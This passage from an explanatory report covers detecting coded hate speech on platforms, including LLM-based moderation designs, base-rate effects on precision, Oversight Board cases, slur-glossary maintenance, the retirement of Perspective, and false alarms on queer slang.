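Consultation more than doubled the moderator's recall, but the moderator on its own did worse than a single question. It found none of the hateful texts about LGBTQ people, possibly because it could answer "unsure", which would count as a miss if nobody followed it up. Step-by-step reasoning is a fairer comparison. The full design's recall was about 16 points higher, but the gain was uneven across groups. For texts about Black people, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning each found 82% of the hateful texts, slightly more than the full design's 80%.

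The gain may come from the added background knowledge rather than the discussion. The community agent is the same model as the moderator, with Wikipedia articles added. Gajewska and colleagues did not report a test that gave those articles to a single model, which would show whether the second opinion also helps. If the articles account for the gain, a single prompt with the relevant text would be simpler.

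Wikipedia is a good source for the history behind an allusion but a poor one for a slur that appeared last month, so a team could give the agent entries from its own glossary instead. The team should not treat the agent's answers as the community's opinion, because no member of the community takes part in producing them.

### Choosing the method for each post

Another design chooses a different method for each post. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sort posts by the information a detector needs to judge them:

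- **Shallow:** The wording is enough. A small classifier related to BERT gives the verdict.
- **Targeted:** The post alludes to a person, place or event. One of their examples describes the Atlantic as a big cup of bubble tea, which can allude to enslaved Africans thrown overboard from ships. A large language model explains the allusion, and a small classifier judges the post and explanation together.
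- **Context-dependent:** The meaning depends on a situation that the post does not describe, as when someone calls a woman "brave" for wearing a certain outfit. A large language model infers the likely situation with the help of written rules, which it has revised after mistakes on training examples.

The last two are treated separately because a model needs different help with each. Looking up facts won't settle whether "brave" is sarcastic, but a model that reasons about the bubble tea without facts may invent an explanation.

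The researchers tested this system, called FAID, on two English and two Chinese datasets. They report that it had the best results overall and took less computing time than other methods based on large language models, although one competing system did better on a few measures. The comparison isn't entirely even because, for targeted posts, FAID also trains on the test posts, using its own predictions as labels. An operator could do this with a batch of stored posts, but not with a comment that must be classified as soon as it arrives.

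The sorting step is the main risk for coined slurs. A small classifier sorts posts into three categories, which it learned from only 15 examples. "I don't want to talk to an Android person like you" contains no obvious allusion, so the classifier could easily send it to the shallow group, where no model would look up the second meaning. A glossary search before the sorting step would catch this case, because any post with a listed expression could go straight to the large language model with the glossary entry.

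## Running a detector on a platform and keeping it current

Insults are rare on most platforms, so a detector's false alarms can easily outnumber the insults it finds. Suppose users write a million posts in a day, and 5,000 of them are insulting. A detector that has a recall of 70% and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts will produce:

- 0.70 × 5,000 = 3,500 insults found
- 0.02 × 995,000 = 19,900 false alarms
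- a precision of 3,500 / 23,400, or 15%

On a test set in which half the posts are insulting, the same detector would have a precision of 97%. An operator should therefore take the recall and the false-alarm rate from the test and recalculate precision for the platform. With recall fixed at 70%, precision depends on the false-alarm rate as follows:

| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | False alarms per million posts | Precision |
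|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,900 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 26% |
| 0.35% | 3,480 | 50% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 90% |

### Removal, review and reduced reach

Deleting every flagged post would remove nearly six harmless posts for each insult and leave 1,500 insults up.

Human reviewers can correct many of the false alarms. At 30 seconds per post, 23,400 posts take 195 hours, or a day's work for about 24 people. If the reviewers correctly judge 90% of the insults and 90% of the harmless posts, they will remove 3,150 insults and 1,990 harmless posts, for a precision of 61%. An equally accurate large language model would give the same result. Neither can catch the 1,500 insults that the detector missed.

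A platform can also leave flagged posts up but show them to fewer people. Suppose each post would normally get 100 views and the platform halves that. The flagged insults would still get 175,000 views, while harmless posts flagged by mistake would lose 995,000. People may not notice that their posts are being shown less, so they won't appeal, and the operator will hear about fewer mistakes.

It makes sense to use a different threshold for each action. The platform could automatically delete only posts that score in a range where nearly all the posts in a hand-checked sample were insults, and send posts with somewhat lower scores to reviewers. Most coded insults will need review, because their wording resembles that of harmless posts.

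Reviewers have to read many posts to count missed insults. In this example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would contain only about 15. Reviewers can find more by checking posts that scored just below the threshold or that users reported, but they need a random sample to estimate how many insults the platform misses overall.

### How Meta handles hateful posts

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) reviews Meta's decisions on two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. The Board is an independent body that Meta funds to review its decisions about posts.

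Two cases before Meta's Oversight Board involved a Brazilian video about football clubs competing for young players and an English comment under an Irish video against racism. Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian video as harmless and took no action on the comment because it could not identify the language with enough confidence. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment, but Meta did not prioritise either for human review. When users appealed, reviewers left both posts up. Meta removed them only after the Board took up the cases.

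A technical fault, which Meta says it has fixed, had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta trains its classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, so if reviewers wrongly leave a coded insult up, the next classifier could learn that such posts are harmless.

Until January 2025 Meta searched for hateful posts and removed them automatically. It now relies mainly on reports from users and partner organisations, except in some cases, such as in countries in crisis. According to the Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, Meta removed 13.2 million hateful posts from Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.6 million a year later. The drop is not a measure of how much hate remains, and Meta also loosened its rules in 2025. Relying on reports probably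 works worst for dog whistles, because outsiders don't recognise them and the in-group has no reason to report them.

The article also gives a figure of 96.3% for hate speech that TikTok removed before anyone reported it. This figure doesn't measure recall, because TikTok cannot count hateful posts that neither its software nor its users noticed.

Meta told the Board that it now uses large language models for a second review, mainly of posts already flagged for removal. Used this way, a model can prevent wrongful removals but cannot find insults that the first classifier missed. No such model checked the two emoji posts.

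In June 2026, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta was shifting more of its human review work to LLMs. On 1 October, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board expects LLMs to explain decisions better, spare reviewers some distressing material and improve moderation in languages with little training data, but warns that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It has had confidential early access to Meta's new system and asks for advice on testing, appeals and when to involve a human. The consultation shows the Board's concerns, but it gives no error rates to show how well the system works.

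### Field studies and campaigners' examples

Several organisations have documented coded hate on large platforms, but their examples don't show how often detectors miss it. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes a study by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe of comments under one TikTok video, posted by the Daily Mail, of a gesture Elon Musk made at an event for President Trump's inauguration. The video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments.

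The researchers collected comments by hand from one TikTok video, chosen for its popularity, and sorted them into praise for Musk, responses in other languages, remarks setting an in-group against outsiders, and far-right codes. The codes included numbers and emojis, such as a taco for Hispanic people. Some users explained to others how to use the codes, so a moderator who reads the replies may find a definition there. One popular video can't represent TikTok as a whole, and the researchers could not see comments that TikTok had already removed.

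ADL's *Coded Hate* reports that extremists use innocuous phrases, symbols and numbers, particularly on mainstream platforms. One of its examples is a video with the hashtag "austrianpainter", which refers to Hitler. The same video includes the phrase "Never lose your smile", which would look harmless on its own.

In its response to the Board's consultation, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video in which the image matters as much as the text. The video shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the words "6 million" and a juice box emoji, used because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell asks platforms to check usernames, comments and audio as well as posts, and argues that they enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with many followers.

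CyberWell is also one of Meta's trusted partners, so it sees many problem posts but isn't a neutral source. Its examples prove that a code exists and that at least one post got past moderation. To estimate how many do, someone would have to label a random sample of posts, including posts that nobody reported.

Civil-liberties groups worry about the opposite error. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* criticizes platforms for adopting large language models without any known systematic assessment of the effect on human rights. This is also advocacy, but it points to the same lack of published measurements.

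### Adding, dating and retiring an expression

Users, moderators and partner organisations can report new expressions to an operator. Someone then has to decide what the detector may do with the expression, and a single yes or no is too crude for that. One workable scheme has five stages:

| Status | Evidence needed | What the detector does |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | One report with an example | Nothing yet |
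| Provisional | Two people who know the community confirm the meaning, and several users have used it | Sends matching posts to human review |
| Active | Reviewers have labelled a random sample of recent uses | Uses the glossary entry to judge posts, and removes them automatically only if harmless uses are very rare |
| Disputed | People who know the expression disagree about its meaning | Sends matching posts to reviewers from the region |
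| Retired | Recent samples contain hardly any insulting uses | Ignores the expression, but keeps it in the archive and old test data |

The labelled sample prevents mass removals of posts that contain common words. If 20 of 200 recent posts containing a word are insults, deleting every post with that word would remove nine harmless posts for each insult.

Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* describes a yearly audit in which operations staff and regional teams review the lists together. A year is a long time to wait for a new slur. For example, "goyslop" spread widely within a few months. Provisional entries could expire after, say, three months unless someone confirms them, and the rest could be reviewed yearly. Meta also treats a listed slur as a violation when the context is unclear and no permitted use applies. This may be reasonable for a word with no harmless sense,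 but it would be a bad rule for a word like "Android", which has one.

Meta keeps a separate list for each market. The Oversight Board reported in 2022 that Meta defines a market as a combination of countries and languages or dialects. With separate lists, Meta could treat *aboki* as a possible insult in Nigerian English but not in Hausa. It could not use them to distinguish the two uses of "Kim yeosa", because both occur in South Korean posts.

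A dispute over the Kenyan word *tugeges* shows what can go wrong when a slur list contains a mistaken entry. Meta had listed the word as a slur against the Kikuyu ethnic group. Citizen Digital's *Meta oversight body considers company’s treatment of political expression in Kenya* reports that Meta's software removed a Facebook comment that applied the word to a group of voters, and that a human reviewer upheld the removal. The user appealed, arguing that the comment was political criticism.

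The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025) told the Oversight Board that Meta had badly misread the word, and that Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission understood it more as a name for blind political followers. The Board overturned the removal. According to its *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech*, the word should not have counted as a slur when the user posted the comment, and Meta's ban had suppressed political debate.

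Human review did not help here because the mistake was in the list. Reviewers who must apply a list will repeat its errors, so they need a way to challenge its entries as well as individual matches. The Board's attention to the time of posting is also a good reason to date every change to the list. Without dates, nobody can check later whether a removal was right given what the word meant at the time.

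### When to retrain, and how to spot a replacement

An operator can add a new expression to the glossary within hours, and a large language model can use the entry immediately. Retraining a classifier takes longer and may make it worse at something else. Testing the classifier monthly on recently added expressions would show when retraining is worthwhile. The classifier needs new examples if its recall on these expressions stays well below its recall on older ones, or if false alarms rise.

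The training data should include randomly chosen posts that the detector did not flag, since a classifier trained only on flagged and reported posts will learn nothing from the insults that everyone missed. Before replacing the old version with a new one, the operator should run both on the same recent posts and on an older test set, and have people check the posts that the two versions classify differently. The operator should also record which version made each decision.

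An expression can fall out of use while the hostility behind it remains. Suppose a slur drops from 400 posts a week to 40. If the users who wrote it have left or moved on to other subjects, its entry may be ready for review. If they are still attacking the same group, they have probably found another word. The next step is to list the words these users wrote more often as the slur declined, and give the list to people who know the community. Some of the words will be names from the news, so a rise alone doesn't show that a word has replaced the slur.

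The count should include posts that the platform blocked or deleted. Otherwise a successful filter would make the slur seem to disappear while people were still trying to post it. If users keep reporting attacks on a group at the same rate but fewer of the reported posts match a glossary entry, the glossary is probably missing something.

### The loss of Perspective and Hatebase

A detector can also become outdated because an outside service it relies on changes or closes. Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it.

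They argue that researchers depended too heavily on a tool they did not control. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers, so the same text could get different scores at different times. Researchers once rescored a set of sentence beginnings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. An operator who saw a similar drop in flags could easily and wrongly conclude that users had become more polite.

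Perspective's scores were also hard to interpret when insults were rare, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose a score of 0.9 really did mean a 90% chance of toxicity in such a collection. The odds would be 9 to 1. If only 0.5% of posts on a platform are insulting, the odds become:

9 × 0.005 / 0.995 = 0.045

That is a probability of about 4%. The calculation assumes that insulting and harmless posts each receive the same range of scores on the platform as in Jigsaw's collection. This is unlikely to be exactly true, but the calculation still shows why nobody should read the score as the chance that a flagged post is an insult.

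Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare new detectors with it even after it closes. Platforms that use Perspective should score a sample of their own posts before then, have people label them, and use the labels to set the threshold for its replacement. They can't simply keep the old threshold, because scores can differ widely between systems. In a 2025 University of Pennsylvania study of seven AI moderation systems, described by the Dominican Republic Post, one system gave much lower scores than the others in many categories, sometimes less than half as high.

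The replacements have weaknesses too. Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the model's name. A model with downloadable weights is safer in this respect because the operator can keep the exact version it tested.

Hatebase, which supplied many of the slurs in research word lists, closed in 2022. Its operators deleted the user data and shut down the API but left the website up as an archive. The archive is still useful for older slurs and as a model for keeping records, since volunteers could log sightings of a word. It doesn't include slurs coined since 2022, and neither do word lists copied from it unless someone has updated them.

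Newer glossaries tend to be narrower. *Matthias J. Becker on the Launch of Digital Hate Review* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the linguist, describes a public lexicon of antisemitic language and more than 300,000 labelled comments in English, French and German. A platform would still need other sources for insults against other groups.

### Whose harmless posts get flagged

False alarms affect some users more than others. *SLAyiNG* tested two hate speech classifiers on 3,405 sentences that contained queer slang and that annotators had judged harmless. A classifier from the pipeline used to prepare Dolma, a large collection of training text for language models, flagged 7.8% of the sentences. A BERT-like model trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.2%.

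In a separate test with 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences, the ToxiGen classifier found 80% of the harmful ones and the Dolma classifier found 29%. The published precision implies that the ToxiGen classifier also flagged about 31% of the harmless sentences, compared with about 6% for the Dolma classifier. Choosing the ToxiGen classifier for its higher recall would therefore mean about five times as many false alarms for people who use this slang.

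Besides reclaimed slurs, the classifiers gave high scores to phrases such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family". Much of this vocabulary comes from Black and Latino drag communities, so a filter can disadvantage the same people for both their sexuality or gender and their dialect. Studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that Perspective also over-flagged African American English. Outsiders could measure the difference but not explain it, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data or how.

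Removing such text from training data could make later models worse at understanding it. Hartmann and colleagues blame toxicity filters, including Perspective, for removing much of the language of these communities. *SLAyiNG* gives some evidence that quality filters are responsible instead. It compared how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing each slang term with the scores Dolma's filters gave those sentences. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with the model's performance, but quality scores did, and the model was worse at predicting terms whose sentences scored low on quality.

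This suggests that quality filters, which are meant to remove badly written text, may remove more queer slang than toxicity filters do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not train a model without the quality filter. Unusual wording could also lower a sentence's quality score and make it hard for a model to predict, even if the filter removed nothing. Teams that clean text before training a detector should still check what their quality filter discards.

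People who report abuse also risk having their posts removed. The Oversight Board searched for popular public posts with the monkey emoji and found that most were about monkeys or were light-hearted jokes. In discussions of Black people, some users used it as an insult, others used it while describing or condemning racism, and others seemed to be Black people joking about themselves. A rule that removed every such post would remove posts by some of the people it was supposed to protect.

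### Whether to leave ambiguous posts up

Even a perfectly maintained glossary cannot show what a writer meant by a phrase such as "from the river to the sea." Hamas uses it in calling for the destruction of Israel, but many activists use it to call for Palestinian independence or a ceasefire. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta oversight board river to the sea hate speech decision*, a copy of an article from The Verge, some companies banned the phrase, while Meta decided that it needed more context. In 2024 a majority of the Oversight Board agreed with Meta and found no call for violence in the three items it reviewed.

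The case for leaving such posts up is strongest for political speech. Removal silences a person who may have meant no harm, and a platform that removes one side's slogans influences the debate. The Board also applies the principle from international human rights law that a restriction should be the least intrusive one that gives adequate protection. Automatic removal is hard to defend under that principle at a precision of 15%.

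The counterargument is that leaving a post up also harms people. A hint works because its author can deny it, so a rule that protects every deniable post also protects deliberate insults. One of the users who reported the monkey emojis said that replacing words with emojis was clearly racist. In a survey the Board cites, more than 44% of respondents of African descent in Ireland had experienced racial harassment, and 34% worried about physical attack. The Board decided that a label or warning screen would not protect people adequately in the emoji cases, and that Meta had to remove both posts.

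Part of the disagreement is about how to weigh the two errors. If p is the probability that a post is an insult, removing it does less expected harm than leaving it up when:

p × harm of a missed insult > (1 − p) × harm of a wrongful removal

If the probability p that a post is an insult is 15%, removing it is justified only if a missed insult does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. If a review raises p to 61%, removal is justified even if a missed insult does only about two-thirds as much harm. Two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about removing the post, because one is thinking of the person it attacks and the other of someone whose political comment disappears. Better detectors can reduce the number of such cases, but people still have to decide how much each error matters.

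A platform can also use milder measures than removal. Instagram sometimes tells users that it has flagged their comment and offers to let them delete it. The Board encourages Meta to keep exploring such measures for ambiguous posts, provided it checks that they work. A prompt may help someone who did not know that a word was insulting, and it delays an innocent writer only briefly. It will do little to stop someone who meant the insult, so the platform still needs reviewers who know the expression.
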